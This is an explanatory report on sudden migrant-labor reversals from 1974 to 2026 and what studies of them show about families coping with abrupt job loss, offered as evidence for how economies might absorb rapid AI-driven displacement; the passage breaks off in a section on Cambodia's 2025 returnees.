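# Sudden Losses of Migrant Work as Evidence on Absorbing Rapid AI Job Loss

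## What is a migrant-labor reversal, and how large and fast have they been?

A migrant-labor reversal is the sudden closing of a source of migrant work, by policy or conflict, after which many workers go home or cannot leave home. Nigeria's government caused one in January 1983 by giving foreigners without papers two weeks to leave. Fighting on the border between Thailand and Cambodia caused another in July 2025. Migrants come and go all the time, and demand for their work varies with the host economy, but in a reversal, a flow that took decades to build stops within weeks or months.

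The place a migrant comes from is the origin, and the place they work is the destination. Much of the movement between them is contract migration, in which an employer or recruiter hires a worker for a fixed term, often two years. The visa usually ties the worker to that employer, and the right to stay ends with the contract. Other migrants cross a border on their own and work without full papers, as most Ghanaians in Nigeria did. Both groups send part of their earnings home as remittances, which pay for food, school fees and building materials, and very often repay the loan that funded the move.

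A reversal affects both returnees, who have come home by choice, through expulsion or after losing their jobs, and people who had a visa, a contract or only a plan to migrate when the destination closed. Returnees' families lose a wage they were living on, while the other families lose one they were counting on, sometimes after borrowing to pay the recruiter. Border officials can count returnees but mostly miss the others, so official totals tend to understate how many households lost a livelihood.

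Absorption means displaced people finding work or other income, and it is judged by pay and job quality as well as by employment. A crane operator who comes back from Dubai and sells phone credit from a stall counts as employed in a labor survey. But the stall is informal work, meaning work without a registered employer, contract or social insurance, and if it pays a fifth of the old wage, absorption has largely failed. Some returnees leave again for another country, which is called re-migration. Low unemployment in the origin country a year later can therefore mean that the home economy absorbed the returnees or that they left again.

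### Why these episodes matter for AI

Migrant-labor reversals are rare cases in which a whole line of work vanished quickly for reasons unrelated to the workers' performance. Economists call this kind of job loss displacement, and most of what they know about it comes from layoffs and plant closures, where the effect of losing a job is harder to isolate. Managers who cut staff choose whom to let go. Firms that close have often been failing for years, and the workers with the best alternatives have already left. If the workers who lose their jobs earn less afterwards, some of the gap may reflect differences that existed before the job loss. A change in Japanese visa rules does not select workers in these ways. Reversals can also be larger than any plant closure. In Cambodia in 2025, the equivalent of nearly a tenth of the country's employed workforce came home in under three weeks.

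If AI systems take over a line of work within a year or two, the people who did it will be in a position partly like that of returning migrants, with many competent workers looking for other jobs at once. Young people who trained for that work and find nobody hiring will resemble the migrants who could not leave. But the migrants' jobs mostly still existed in a country where they could no longer work, whereas an automated job is gone for everyone. Returnees also usually came home to economies much poorer than those with the most office work to automate. The episodes are probably better evidence on what families and governments do in the first months of a large shock than on what new work eventually appears.

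### How researchers isolate the effect of a closure

A natural experiment is an event outside people's control that hits some groups harder than others, so comparing the groups reveals its effect. Migrant-labor reversals can qualify because the decisions that cause them usually have little to do with conditions in the particular towns migrants come from. Japan tightened visas in 2005 for reasons unrelated to differences between Philippine provinces, but some provinces had sent many more workers there than others. A place's dependence on the lost work is called its exposure.

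The standard way to study such an event is a difference-in-differences comparison, which compares the change over time in a harder-hit group with the change in a less-hit group. Suppose a destination shuts out workers from one country. In that country's East province, 30 of every 100 households have someone working in the destination, compared with 5 of every 100 in the West province. In the same year, a drought costs every household in the home country $10 a month.

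| Average monthly household income | East (30% exposed) | West (5% exposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the closure | $200 | $180 |
| After the closure | $160 | $165 |
| Change | −$40 | −$15 |

The closure lowered East's monthly average by $25 per household. East's average fell by $40 and the other province's by $15, and because the drought struck both equally, subtracting one fall from the other removes its effect. East's $40 fall alone overstates the effect of the closure because it includes the drought's. The $5 gap between the provinces afterwards understates it because East started out $20 richer. The share of households with a migrant was 25 percentage points higher in East, so a $25 difference in the average implies that each household with a migrant lost about $100 a month (25 ÷ 0.25).

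This method assumes that without the closure, the two provinces' incomes would have changed by the same amount. Researchers usually test this by checking whether the groups' incomes moved together in earlier years. The method has two other weaknesses, which grow with the size of the shock. The first is spillover, an effect on people who did not themselves lose a job. If returnees from East move to West and push down pay there, the estimate will be too small. The second is that the comparison removes the effect of anything that hits the whole country equally, which includes the drought but also harm from the closure itself, such as a currency that weakens because remittances have collapsed. If a reversal sends home a tenth of a country's workers, much of the damage may come from such nationwide effects.

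### Seven episodes, 1974 to 2025

The counts below for episodes up to 2013 are rounded from estimates that differ widely, in some cases by hundreds of thousands. Returnees often included children. Where there were many, the table compares all returnees with the whole population, because any share of the labor force would be a guess.

| Episode | Cause | People | Size relative to the origin | Time taken |
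|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi, 1974 | Order by the origin's own president, who halted recruitment for South African mines and called miners home after an air crash killed more than 70 of them | About 120,000 | Roughly a tenth of working-age men | About two years, as contracts ran out |
| Ghanaians in Nigeria, 1983 | Government expulsion order against foreigners without papers, during an oil slump | About 1 million Ghanaians, among perhaps 2 million foreigners | About 8% of the population | Two weeks' notice for most |
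| Yemenis in Saudi Arabia, 1990 | Rule change in a political dispute over the Gulf crisis: Yemenis lost their exemption from needing a Saudi sponsor | About 800,000 | About 7% of the population | About two months |
| Jordanians and Palestinians in Kuwait and the Gulf, 1990–91 | Mixture: flight from Iraq's invasion, then Kuwait's refusal to readmit most of them | About 300,000 to Jordan | About 9% of the population | About a year |
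| Filipino entertainers in Japan, 2005 | Visa rule change, after US criticism of Japan over human trafficking | From about 80,000 entries in 2004 to under 10,000 in 2006 | About 0.2% of the labor force | Under two years |
| Ethiopians in Saudi Arabia, 2013 | Enforcement of labor and residence law after an amnesty expired | About 160,000, among many other nationalities | Under 0.5% of the labor force | About four months |
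| Cambodians in Thailand, 2025 | Armed conflict at the border | About 910,000 | Nearly 10% of the employed labor force | 18 days |

Nigeria's order came at the end of an oil boom that had drawn in Ghanaians through the 1970s while Ghana's own economy shrank. A 1979 regional treaty let West Africans visit one another's countries for ninety days without a visa, and many stayed longer. By January 1983 oil revenue had fallen, and Nigeria had an election due that year. On January 17 the interior minister, Ali Baba, announced that foreigners without residence papers had to leave by the end of the month, though skilled workers got an extra month. The road home ran through Benin and Togo. Ghana's military government had closed its land border the previous September to stop smuggling, and Togo and Benin closed theirs to avoid being left with the travelers. Large crowds waited at border posts and on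 the Lagos docks until Ghana reopened its border on January 29. The returnees arrived in a country already short of food, in a year of drought and bushfires. Nigeria carried out a second, smaller expulsion in 1985.

Saudi Arabia's 2013 crackdown on foreign workers enforced existing rules. Under the Gulf's sponsorship system, a foreigner may work only for the employer who sponsors the visa, and millions were working for someone else. In 2011 the government had begun grading companies by their share of Saudi staff and refusing new visas to those with the worst grades. In the spring of 2013 it tightened the penalties and declared an amnesty, which it extended to November 3. Police raids began the next day. Millions of workers used the amnesty to put their papers in order, and a great many others left. In October, alarmed by reports of abuse, Ethiopia's government had barred its citizens from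 going to the Middle East for work, a ban it kept for more than four years. The Saudi police then sent home Ethiopians who were already in Saudi Arabia.

*Demographic and Economic Profile of Returned Migrant Labourers* (2025), a briefing from the Cambodia Development Resource Institute (CDRI) in Phnom Penh, dates the start of the Cambodians' return from Thailand to the outbreak of violence on July 24, 2025, and puts the number home by August 11 at around 910,000. No Thai law expelled them. CDRI had estimated from a 2023 household survey that 1.1 million Cambodians were working in Thailand, but thought this was too low because a survey of homes in Cambodia misses families who have moved to Thailand entirely. Most of the migrants therefore went home, but some stayed. If all the returnees found work in Cambodia, its employed labor force would grow by nearly 10%, but the number of vacancies made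 that unlikely.

Japan's case was far smaller than these, and it worked differently. Filipino entertainers went to Japan on contracts of up to six months and routinely came home between them. When Japan stopped accepting a Philippine government certificate as proof of a performer's training, women who expected to go back could not, but almost no one was stranded abroad. The loss was concentrated in certain towns and barely affected the rest of the Philippines, so economists could use it to study how Filipino families coped.

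### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Three more reversals were under way in 2026, and in each the number of people who went home differs greatly from the number who could no longer leave.

| Case | Went home or had to leave | Could no longer go |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2025: 310,000–315,000 removals, plus an estimated 210,000–405,000 extra voluntary departures | Legal entries down 2.2 million since January 2025, including 1 million workers |
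| South Africa | By October 6, 2026: about 197,000 to Zimbabwe; between 57,000 and 87,000 to Malawi | Not in the official counts |
| Gulf states, for Nepalis | Some layoffs and unpaid leave, without a published total | About 20,500 with visas in hand stranded in March 2026; new approvals down 52% by September |

The American numbers are the largest and the most uncertain. *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows in 2025 and 2026* (Edelberg, Veuger and Watson, 2026) builds its estimate for 2025 from visa, border and deportation records. It estimates that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency, removed 310,000 to 315,000 people, not many more than the roughly 285,000 removed in 2024. But in fiscal 2024 ICE initiated only 18% of these removals, and nearly all the rest were of recent border crossers. In 2025 most of those removed came from the interior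 of the country and were far more likely to have had jobs and homes there. The estimate of extra voluntary departures is less certain because it assumes that departures rise in step with deportations. The Congressional Budget Office assumed that departures fall when enforcement rises, and it estimated positive net migration of about 400,000 for the same year.

Arrivals fell much further than departures rose. Border officials released about 1.41 million people into the country on parole or with a date in immigration court in 2024, but Edelberg and colleagues estimate that they released no more than 70,000 in 2025. Refugee admissions fell from around 105,000 to at most 12,000. The same research project revised its totals in Brookings' *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows, 2025–2028* (2026). Gooding's *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans* (2026)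 reports that net migration is now estimated at between −260,000 and −70,000 for 2025 and between −890,000 and −340,000 for 2026, and that total arrivals dropped from around 4.7 million in 2024 to 2.6 million in 2025. That drop of about 2.1 million is three to four times the number of people whom the government removed or frightened into leaving. Xu's *Legal Immigration Entry Cuts Hit 2.2 Million* (2026) found that workers made up 1 million of the legal entries lost since January 2025.

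Removals have not surged since. In January the economists estimated that they could reach 510,000 in 2026, but by December the projection was 284,000 to 308,000, according to The Straits Times' *US population poised for historic decline under Trump's immigration crackdown* (2026). After the November midterm elections, President Trump conceded that the deportation policy may have been "too tough", though the White House says large-scale enforcement will continue.

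Some published figures for departures are much larger. The National Foundation for American Policy's *U.S. Labor Force Analysis* (2026) reports 1.4 million fewer foreign-born workers in June 2026 than in January 2025, and Schladen's *Where have the workers gone?* (2026) relays an analyst's claim that 2.1 million working-age foreign-born men have left. The first figure comes from the government's monthly household survey, and the second appears to as well. Statisticians weight that survey to match population totals they projected in advance. If fewer immigrants respond, whether because they have left or because they are afraid, the weights shift toward everyone else. As a result, the same data that imply 2 million missing immigrants also imply an implausible increase of more than 2 million in the US-born population. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Population Estimates Show Historic Decline in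 Net International Migration* (2026) warns that a drop in the survey may reflect non-response as well as emigration. The foundation concedes that the survey is imprecise but points out that the weighting can also hide losses, since it scales up the immigrants who remain. That may be true, but the estimate built from separate records of arrivals and departures is still more reliable.

South Africa's exodus began in late May 2026 and had several causes. The government was cracking down on undocumented migrants, and protest groups had declared June 30 a "deadline" for migrants in the country illegally to leave. Mobs went door to door, threatening people and burning houses and shops, including those of some migrants with legal status. ABC News' *More than 178,000 immigrants have suddenly fled or been deported* (2026), an Associated Press report, added up home governments' figures in early August.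 South Africa had officially deported only about 19,000 of the 178,000 people who had left, in a count that began in April. Most of the others had accepted offers of repatriation from South Africa or their own governments, or had made their own way. Pilane's *South Africa scales down repatriation efforts as migration rates decline* (2026) reported a much lower South African tally of just over 68,000 people processed for repatriation or deportation by late July.

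*Zimbabweans returning from South Africa decline, government says* (The Zimbabwean, 2026) updates the August total. As of October 6, Zimbabwe had counted 42,553 people who returned with state help and 154,741 who returned on their own. *Zimbabwe's South Africa Repatriations Decline* (allAfrica, 2026) reports the same figures, and the government says returns have since slowed markedly. The total is a little over 1% of Zimbabwe's population, a small share compared with Ghana's in 1983. Children made up 43% of those who returned with state help, so the number of returnees is a poor measure of jobs lost.

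Malawi and Zimbabwe give different counts of Malawians returning home. Viano (2026), in *Voluntary repatriation of Malawians concludes Wednesday*, reported 56,723 arrivals by early August, 38,866 of them men, as the disaster agency prepared to close its program. By October, Zimbabwe said that it had helped 87,012 Malawians pass through on their way home. Later travelers and people who never registered with the program may explain part of the gap. The two countries together received about 254,000 people in little more than four months using the lower figure for Malawi, or about 284,000 using the higher one.

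The departures also left employers in South Africa short of workers. A farmer on the north coast lost up to 80% of a cane-cutting crew almost overnight, according to The Citizen's *South Africa's migrant exodus leaves employers short-handed* (2026). The official figures do not cover Zimbabweans and Malawians who would have gone south for work in the second half of the year but stayed home.

For Nepalis in the Gulf, by contrast, the evidence is mostly about people who could not go. The United States and Israel began strikes on Iran on February 28, 2026, and Nepal's government stopped issuing labor permits the next day. The Kathmandu Post's *Over 2,000 Nepali denied labour permits daily as tensions persist* (2026) cites a recruiters' association official's figure of about 20,500 people who already held Gulf visas but were waiting for permits, 10,000 of them bound for the United Arab Emirates.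 Karki's *Labour permits reopened for 12 countries, including Gulf states* (2026) reports that Nepal resumed approvals on April 20 for twelve countries, including Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar. Part of the fall in departures therefore came from Nepal's own restrictions, which were meant to protect its citizens, and part came from lower demand in the Gulf. MEED's *Iran conflict curbs migrant labour flows to Gulf* (2026) describes a sharp drop in departures from several sending countries by June.

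In September, The Kathmandu Post's *Gulf job opportunities are narrowing for Nepalis* (2026) reported that new labor approvals had fallen 52% since the war began. About 1.9 million Nepalis work in the Gulf, nearly 60% of all those abroad. Total Nepali labor migration fell much less. Peoples' Review's *Nepali labour migration falls below 800,000 after three years* (2026) puts the permits issued in the year to mid-July at 792,187, down 47,079, or about 6%. The war covered only four and a half months of that year, and the total includes every destination and apparently renewals as well as first-time permits. Himal Press' *Foreign employment approvals down 4.99% in 11 months* (2026) reports that monthly approvals fell from 70,503 in the month before the war to 52,944 in the month it began, then reached 74,429 by the month to mid-May, after permits resumed. Workers with jobs to return to and workers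 bound for other countries seem to have kept migrating while first-time hiring for the Gulf shrank.

Remittances to Nepal even rose, by 41.2% over the ten months to mid-May, to a record 1,916.9 billion rupees. More than seven of those months came before the war, so the rise is little evidence of the war's effect. It is consistent with a reversal that begins with hiring, because people already abroad keep earning and sending money home, while the first households to lose out are those whose would-be migrants never left.

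Some workers still employed abroad have lost their pay. In March, the Abu Dhabi hotel where Arun Rai worked as a chef cut its staff to a fifth and sent the others home on unpaid leave, promising to call them back in three or four months. Rai's wages of about 7,000 dirhams a month stopped. Nearly seven months later, Rai told The Kathmandu Post that the hotel had not called, the visa had a month left, and taking another job was impossible because the hotel had not released Rai from the old one. By mid-November, new approvals for Qatar had fallen 35% since the start of the war, and The Kathmandu Post's *Qatar’s economic slump puts Nepali workers’ jobs at risk* (2026) reported more complaints of layoffs and delayed wages from Nepalis already working there, so larger numbers may yet come home.

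## How did families cope when the wage from abroad stopped?

When pay like Arun Rai's stops, the family at home has only a few ways to respond. Adults who weren't earning can look for jobs, children can start work, and people with jobs can ask for more hours. The family can spend its savings, borrow, or sell animals, jewelry or land. It can cut spending by eating less or taking a child out of school. Someone else can go abroad instead. Some of these responses do little harm later on, since an adult who takes a second job can drop it when things improve. Others do lasting harm, because a child who leaves school at thirteen may never go back, and a family that sells its field has to buy the food it used to grow.

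Work at home rarely replaces the whole wage. Yang, Batista and colleagues (2026) report in *International Migration*, a review of the research, that people who move from developing to high-income countries commonly earn 300–400% more than before. They also report that when something goes wrong at home, remittances replace a substantial share of the income the family loses. A family whose migrant can no longer work abroad therefore loses both its highest wage and its protection against other losses of income.

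### Filipino entertainers after 2005

The most detailed evidence on how families responded comes from Japan's visa change. The Filipino women it affected had contracts as singers and dancers but mostly worked as hostesses in nightclubs. *Banned from the Band* (Theoharides 2015), a working paper, puts their average pay in 2004 at $1,857 a month, compared with $417 for other Filipinos on new overseas contracts and $87 for the average worker in the Philippines. They were 25 on average and had 9.4 years of schooling, less than a high school education, while other contract migrants had 13.3. Some of the jobs were abusive. Employers held back wages until the end of the contract, and some women worked off debts for their training. Researchers disagree about how common forced prostitution was.

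From 2005 Japan required entertainers to have two years of education or training in performance, whereas the Philippine certificate had taken six months or less to earn. The Philippine government asked for a transition period, which Japan refused, according to BusinessMirror's *Big in Japan* (2019). In 2004 entertainers made up a quarter of all new contract workers leaving the Philippines. New entertainer contracts fell from 71,108 that year to about 6,700 in 2006 and 925 in 2011.

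Theoharides matched two sets of government records, one with each migrant's occupation and the other with a home address, to work out how many entertainers each of 77 provinces had sent. The provinces around Manila and a few in the south had sent far more than the rest. Information about work at home came from the national labor force survey. The estimates come from this equation:

Yₚₜ = β₀ + β₁ (Postₜ × Shareₚ) + αₚ + δₜ + εₚₜ

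- Yₚₜ is the outcome in province p in year t, such as the percentage of the working population that left on new overseas contracts, or the percentage of young children who worked.
- Postₜ is 1 from 2006 onward and 0 up to 2004. The analysis leaves out 2005 because the rule took effect partway through the year.
- Shareₚ is the province's exposure: the number of entertainers it sent in 1993 as a percentage of its working population. Using a year so long before the ban makes it unlikely that the ban's causes or effects influenced the shares.
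- αₚ is a separate constant for each province, which removes lasting differences between provinces.
- δₜ is a separate constant for each year, which removes anything that hit all provinces equally.
- β₀ is an overall constant, and εₚₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.
- β₁ is the answer: how much more the outcome changed after the ban for each extra percentage point of exposure.

This is the same subtraction as in the East and West example, but with 77 provinces and many levels of exposure. The preferred version also allows provinces that began with different levels of schooling, unemployment and urbanization to follow different trends.

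For total migration, β₁ was −0.883, the estimated change for each percentage point of exposure. Typical provinces differed by much less than a point, so Theoharides compares provinces at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure, which were only 0.03 points apart. Multiplying 0.03 by 0.883 gives an extra fall of about 0.026 points in the share of the working population leaving the more exposed province each year. That share was about 0.26% before the ban, so migration fell about 10.1% more in the more exposed province. An average province had been sending 1,654 people a year, so this amounts to 167 fewer.

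The table gives the results for work at home, all from the 2015 working paper. The last column shows the same comparison between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The changes are percentages of the earlier level, so a 2.1% increase in child labor means a rise from 3.26% of children to about 3.33%.

| Outcome | Average before the ban | Extra change in more exposed provinces |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 5–12 who worked at least an hour a week | 3.26% | +2.1% |
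| People with a job who wanted more work | 3.23% | +5.6% |
| People in seasonal, casual or temporary work | 12.32% | +2.1% |
| Working-age people with a job or looking for one | 70.75% | +0.27% |
| Women in the labor force without work | 6.09% | +2.0% |
| Weekly hours worked | 39.3 | No clear change |

Families seem to have tried to work more, with only partial success. More people wanted extra work, but hours did not rise, and the jobs people found were more often temporary. A more exposed province had about 105 more young children working, or 0.6 for every migrant who no longer left. Children counted as working if they worked as little as an hour a week, so a child in this group may well still have been in school.

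The increase in the number of adults working or looking for work is harder to believe. It amounts to 3,985 people in the average province, or about 24 for every missing migrant. Theoharides points out that 24 people on the average Philippine wage would earn roughly what one entertainer did. But the entertainers earned that pay on contracts that averaged less than five months. And even if each migrant supported four households, as the same paper estimates, each household would have had to send six more people to look for work. Some of the increase may have come from neighbors whose customers had less to spend, or from the combined effect of several years of missing migrants. Participation may also have been rising faster in the more exposed provinces before the ban. The estimate of that earlier trend is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but if the trend was real and continued, it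 could account for the whole effect. This objection applies less to the child labor result because the earlier trend in child labor was much smaller.

The effects also grew over time. The yearly estimates imply that child labor was about 1% higher in the more exposed provinces in 2006 and nearly 5% higher in 2011. The effect on the share of workers looking for more work grew from about 5% to about 14%. Theoharides suggests that families coped at first, then changed how they worked as the loss of income began to affect them. They may have been living on savings or loans, but the labor survey has no data on either. The global financial crisis also came in the middle of this period. If it hurt the urban provinces that had sent entertainers more than it hurt other provinces, some of the later increase came from the crisis rather than from the loss of work in Japan.

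The published version, *The unintended consequences of migration policy on origin-country labor market decisions* (Theoharides 2020), also finds more child labor and more people in the labor force, and it finds that income fell in the places that had sent entertainers. The extra work at home therefore did not make up for the lost pay.

### Why other kinds of migration fell too

In both versions of the study, total migration fell by more than the number of lost entertainer jobs. It might have been expected to fall by less, with some of the women barred from Japan becoming maids in Hong Kong or factory workers in Taiwan instead.

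Theoharides tested whether the ban also reduced migration by people who weren't entertainers. Provinces with many entertainers in 1993 still had many in 2004, but the differences had narrowed, and each extra percentage point in 1993 went with only 0.44 extra points in 2004. If only entertainer jobs had disappeared, each extra point in 1993 should have meant that total migration fell by about 0.44 points more. Entertainer migration fell by 0.465 points more, close to that prediction, but total migration fell by 0.883 points more. If there were no spillover onto other migrants, a gap this large would turn up by chance about 7 times in 100.

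In the more exposed provinces, departures seem to have fallen in more than half of the other 37 occupations analyzed. The declines are clear for production workers and carpenters but less certain for caregivers, plumbers and welders. Domestic helpers had the largest drop, but their numbers had already been falling faster in those provinces before 2005. Departures of men also seem to have fallen, but the estimates have a wide margin of error.

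The working paper proposes two reasons why migration for other jobs also fell: families could no longer pay the fees, and recruiters left. Going abroad costs money in advance, and a sister's earnings in Japan may have paid for her brother's job as a carpenter in Saudi Arabia. Agencies that visited a town to sign up entertainers usually hired for other jobs on the same trip, and they had less reason to come once the entertainer business ended. Theoharides does not test one reason against the other, and a drop in carpenters' departures fits both. If fees were the problem, migration should have fallen mainly among the entertainers' relatives, but if recruiters left, it should have fallen across the whole town. Provincial averages cannot distinguish the two.

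Several obstacles help explain why the women themselves did not switch to other work abroad. They had much less schooling than other migrants, and far more Filipinos wanted to work abroad than there were jobs. Most people also found work overseas through relatives, neighbors and recruiters who knew only one destination and one occupation.

The size of the spillover is uncertain. The coefficients imply that almost one other migrant stayed home for every barred entertainer, but the paper's head counts, 127 fewer entertainers out of 167 fewer migrants, imply about one for every three. The result also depends heavily on the four districts of Metro Manila, which had by far the highest exposure. Without them, the estimate for total migration shrinks to −0.355, which is no more than the ban alone would explain, and its margin of error includes zero. The yearly estimates suggest that the extra fall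 in migration had shrunk by about two-thirds by 2009, so other kinds of migration may have been recovering. Even then, jobs in other countries or occupations were not replacing the ones lost in Japan.

### Indonesia's ban on domestic work in Saudi Arabia

In June 2011 Saudi Arabia executed Ruyati binti Sapubi, an Indonesian maid convicted of killing her employer's wife. Indonesia's government, already under pressure over the abuse of maids, announced that it would bar women from going to Saudi Arabia as domestic workers, and the Saudi government stopped issuing them permits. Recorded departures of Indonesian women to Saudi Arabia fell from 203,625 in 2010 to 18,356 in 2012. Departures to Singapore, Taiwan and Hong Kong rose gradually but made up for only part of the drop. These destinations required more schooling, and half of Indonesia's female migrants had finished only primary school.

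*Intended versus unintended consequences of migration restriction policies* (Makovec, Purnamasari and colleagues, 2018) compares 54 districts where most female migrants had gone to Saudi Arabia in 2005 with 243 other districts, using difference-in-differences on large national surveys from 2004 to 2014. In a census of villages, migration from the 54 districts fell by about 20% relative to the others.

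More people in the exposed districts did informal work, and unemployment did not rise. The share of women in informal work rose by 1.3 percentage points, or 4.2%, and the share of men by 1.7 points, or 3.8%. Farm work also rose, by 1.6 points among women and 2.3 points among men. About 132,000 more women did informal work, roughly two-thirds of the number who had been going to Saudi Arabia each year, although Makovec and colleagues describe the link between the two figures as speculation. The increase did not depend on women coming home. The ban stopped new departures, so the extra workers were mostly people who would otherwise have left, and relatives and neighbors who now needed to earn more.

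Household spending per person did not change detectably, and the economists conclude that rural areas could absorb the extra workers. They also describe the move into informal work as a decline in job quality, so the ban's effect on employment looks better than its effect on livelihoods.

The spending result is also weaker than it looks. Women working abroad made up about 0.4% of the population in the exposed districts. If each had three relatives at home and those relatives cut their spending by a third, average spending in the district would fall by only about 0.4%. A survey could easily miss a drop that small, even though the affected families would be much poorer.

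Junior secondary enrollment in the exposed districts rose by 3.1 percentage points for boys and 3.8 for girls. Makovec and colleagues suggest that mothers who stayed home may have kept their children in school, and that daughters may have had less housework. Families may also have wanted daughters to qualify for jobs in Hong Kong or Singapore, which require junior secondary education. Boys' enrollment rose almost as much as girls', which fits the mother's presence better than the explanations that concern only daughters.

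The results held when the researchers changed the cutoff for counting a district as exposed, and a similar test on districts that sent women mainly to other countries found no effects. But official records leave out people who travel without papers, and such travel may have increased after the ban.

Cinque and Reiners (2022), in *Confined to Stay*, studied the ban together with natural disasters, which families could previously get through by sending someone abroad. The ban did the most harm in places that suffered another economic shock.

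### Bangladesh and Nepal in 2020

During the COVID-19 pandemic, migration and the home economy failed together. Barker, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Migration and resilience during a global crisis*, had already surveyed four groups in Bangladesh and Nepal for other projects, so they knew which households had relied on migration before the crisis. They phoned the same people between April and June 2020 and compared how much each household's situation had changed. Their equation was much like the one for Philippine provinces, but it used households or workers instead of provinces and a yes-or-no measure of dependence on migration instead of the share.

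| Group interviewed in 2020 | Fall in earnings | People who relied on migration, compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| 3,233 households that had entered a Bangladeshi lottery for visas to Malaysia | 48% among lottery losers | Winners' earnings fell 14% more; equal food insecurity |
| 1,419 poorer rural households in western Nepal | 52% | Earnings fell 14% more, which could be chance; much more food insecurity |
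| 292 landless rural households in northern Bangladesh | Nearly two-thirds | Too few households to compare earnings; food insecurity 18 percentage points higher |
| 2,682 day laborers in nine Bangladeshi cities | 74% | Earnings of those from elsewhere fell 12% more |

The lottery group provides the cleanest comparison. In 2013, nearly 1.5 million Bangladeshis applied for about 30,000 visas to work in Malaysia, and a random draw decided who got one. Winners and losers were alike before the draw, so later differences between them come from winning. Over the next few years, winning roughly doubled the income of households whose applicant went abroad. By the spring of 2020, winners were earning no more than losers. In late 2018, 2% of households in each group reported running short of food in the previous month. In June 2020, 48% in each group reported running short in the previous week alone.

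Seven years of higher pay had not left families with enough in reserve to stay fed. The winners' households may have spent the money on things that are hard to sell in a crisis, such as houses or schooling, though the phone interviews did not cover this. Only 2% of the applicants had returned to Bangladesh since February, but many more had stopped working, so their families lost the wage while they were still abroad, much as Rai's family would.

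The poorer rural groups had migrated for a different reason, leaving for a few months at a time to get through the hungry season before the harvest. Before the pandemic, their families had eaten about as well as those of non-migrants. In April 2020, more than 30% of migrant households in northern Bangladesh cut back on food for over half the month, even though April is harvest time. The share at the usual worst point of the year was 25%. In Nepal, migrant and non-migrant households lost similar amounts of income, but migrant households went short of food far more often. Migrant households had coped with bad months by sending someone to the city or to India, and they could no longer do that.

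Neighbors could not help much either. In Nepalese and Bangladeshi villages with many migrants, families without migrants also went short of food. Among the Bangladeshi families studied, only those without migrants in places where few people migrated ate normally. A family can borrow rice from a neighbor with a different source of income, but in the villages with many migrants, too many families had depended on migrant wages.

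Official figures missed most of the fall in remittances. The World Bank's database showed remittances to Bangladesh falling by 5% in the second quarter of 2020 and remittances to Nepal not falling, while the lottery households reported a fall of 61% and the Nepalese households a fall of 65%. Barker and colleagues attribute much of the difference to cash that migrants carry home or send with friends, which banks don't record. This is a reason to be cautious about Nepal's record remittances during the Gulf war, although workers in the Gulf are probably more likely to use banks than seasonal workers in India are.

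These surveys cover only the first months of the pandemic, and the calls lasted no more than twenty minutes. The lockdowns also closed jobs at home, so families had few chances to make up for the lost wages by working more. The results probably show what happens when nearly every way of coping fails at once, rather than when only the work abroad disappears.

### Where the studies disagree and what they miss

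The studies measured different responses, and none of them covers the whole list.

| Response | Philippines (2015 working paper) | Indonesia | Bangladesh and Nepal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More adults work | More looked for work; more took temporary jobs | More informal and farm work | Work fell |
| Children work | Increased | Not studied | Not studied |
| Longer hours | Wanted, but hours did not rise | Not studied | Not studied |
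| Use savings, sell assets or borrow | Not studied | Not studied | Not studied |
| Schooling | Not studied | Junior secondary enrollment rose | Not studied |
| Spend or eat less | Not studied | No detectable change | Food shortages rose sharply |
| Someone else migrates | Other migration fell too | Other destinations made up part of the drop | Travel restrictions prevented it |

The studies differ most on children, who worked more in the Philippines but stayed in school longer in Indonesia. Both findings can be true, since a child can work for an hour a week and still attend school, and neither study measured the other's outcome. The families' circumstances also differed. An Indonesian domestic worker was typically a middle-aged mother who would have left her children behind, so the ban kept a parent at home. The Filipino entertainers were younger and went abroad for less than five months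 at a time, so their families gained less time with them. Those families also lost a much larger wage. Whether children benefit may depend on whether the migrant's time or money mattered more to them. The evidence on schooling in Malawi, covered in a later section, concerns families who had received a great deal of money.

The studies also differ on living standards. Income fell in the Philippines and food ran short in Bangladesh and Nepal, while spending in Indonesia did not change detectably. Some of the difference comes from method. Barker and colleagues followed individual households and could identify those that had lost a migrant's wage, but the Indonesian study averaged such households with thousands of others. Some also comes from circumstances, because Indonesian farms and markets were open in 2011 and could take on more workers.

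The evidence on migration is more consistent. In the Philippines and Indonesia, most people who lost access to one destination country did not find another, at least within the first few years. In both countries, the alternatives required more education than most of the displaced workers had.

The biggest gap in the evidence is debt. A family that borrows can keep everyone fed and in school for a year or two and will appear to be coping in a labor survey, but it later has to repay the loan with interest out of a smaller income. Child labor in the Philippines rose slowly, perhaps because families first borrowed or spent their savings and then sent children to work, or perhaps because other jobs became scarcer. Many migrants had also borrowed to pay recruiters before they left, and none of the three main studies shows what happened to those loans. This gap matters most in countries where families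 already owed a lot when the work stopped, as many did in Cambodia in 2025.

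## What happened when Cambodia took back nearly a million workers in 2025?

Many of the Cambodians who worked in Thailand had gone there to pay off loans. When a border conflict sent them home in the summer of 2025, they lost their wages, and those with loans still had to repay them. Cambodian officials kept publishing counts of how many returnees had found work, so the case offers rare evidence on how quickly a poor economy can take back a tenth of its workforce, and at what pay. The officials' account differs sharply from what returnees told two human rights groups.

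### The return from Thailand

Tension on the Thai-Cambodian border rose in May 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia*, based on interviews with 56 returnees in the border province of Banteay Meanchey, gives the order of events. On June 14 Hun Sen, the president of Cambodia's Senate, urged all Cambodians in Thailand to come home, saying they risked expulsion or mistreatment there. Prime Minister Hun Manet, his son, said the government was ready to receive them, and the labor ministry promised more than 70,000 jobs. On June 23 Thailand closed every land crossing except to migrant workers going back to Cambodia, so anyone who went home by road after that could not return the same way. The two armies fought from July 24 to July 28.

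Returnees described market traders who refused to sell them food and police who went door to door checking papers and demanding money. One man saw about 50 Thai men, some on motorbikes, looking for Cambodians to attack. Some returnees also came back because they believed the Cambodian government's offer of work. A 53-year-old woman had read that there were jobs for people who came home, but she found none.

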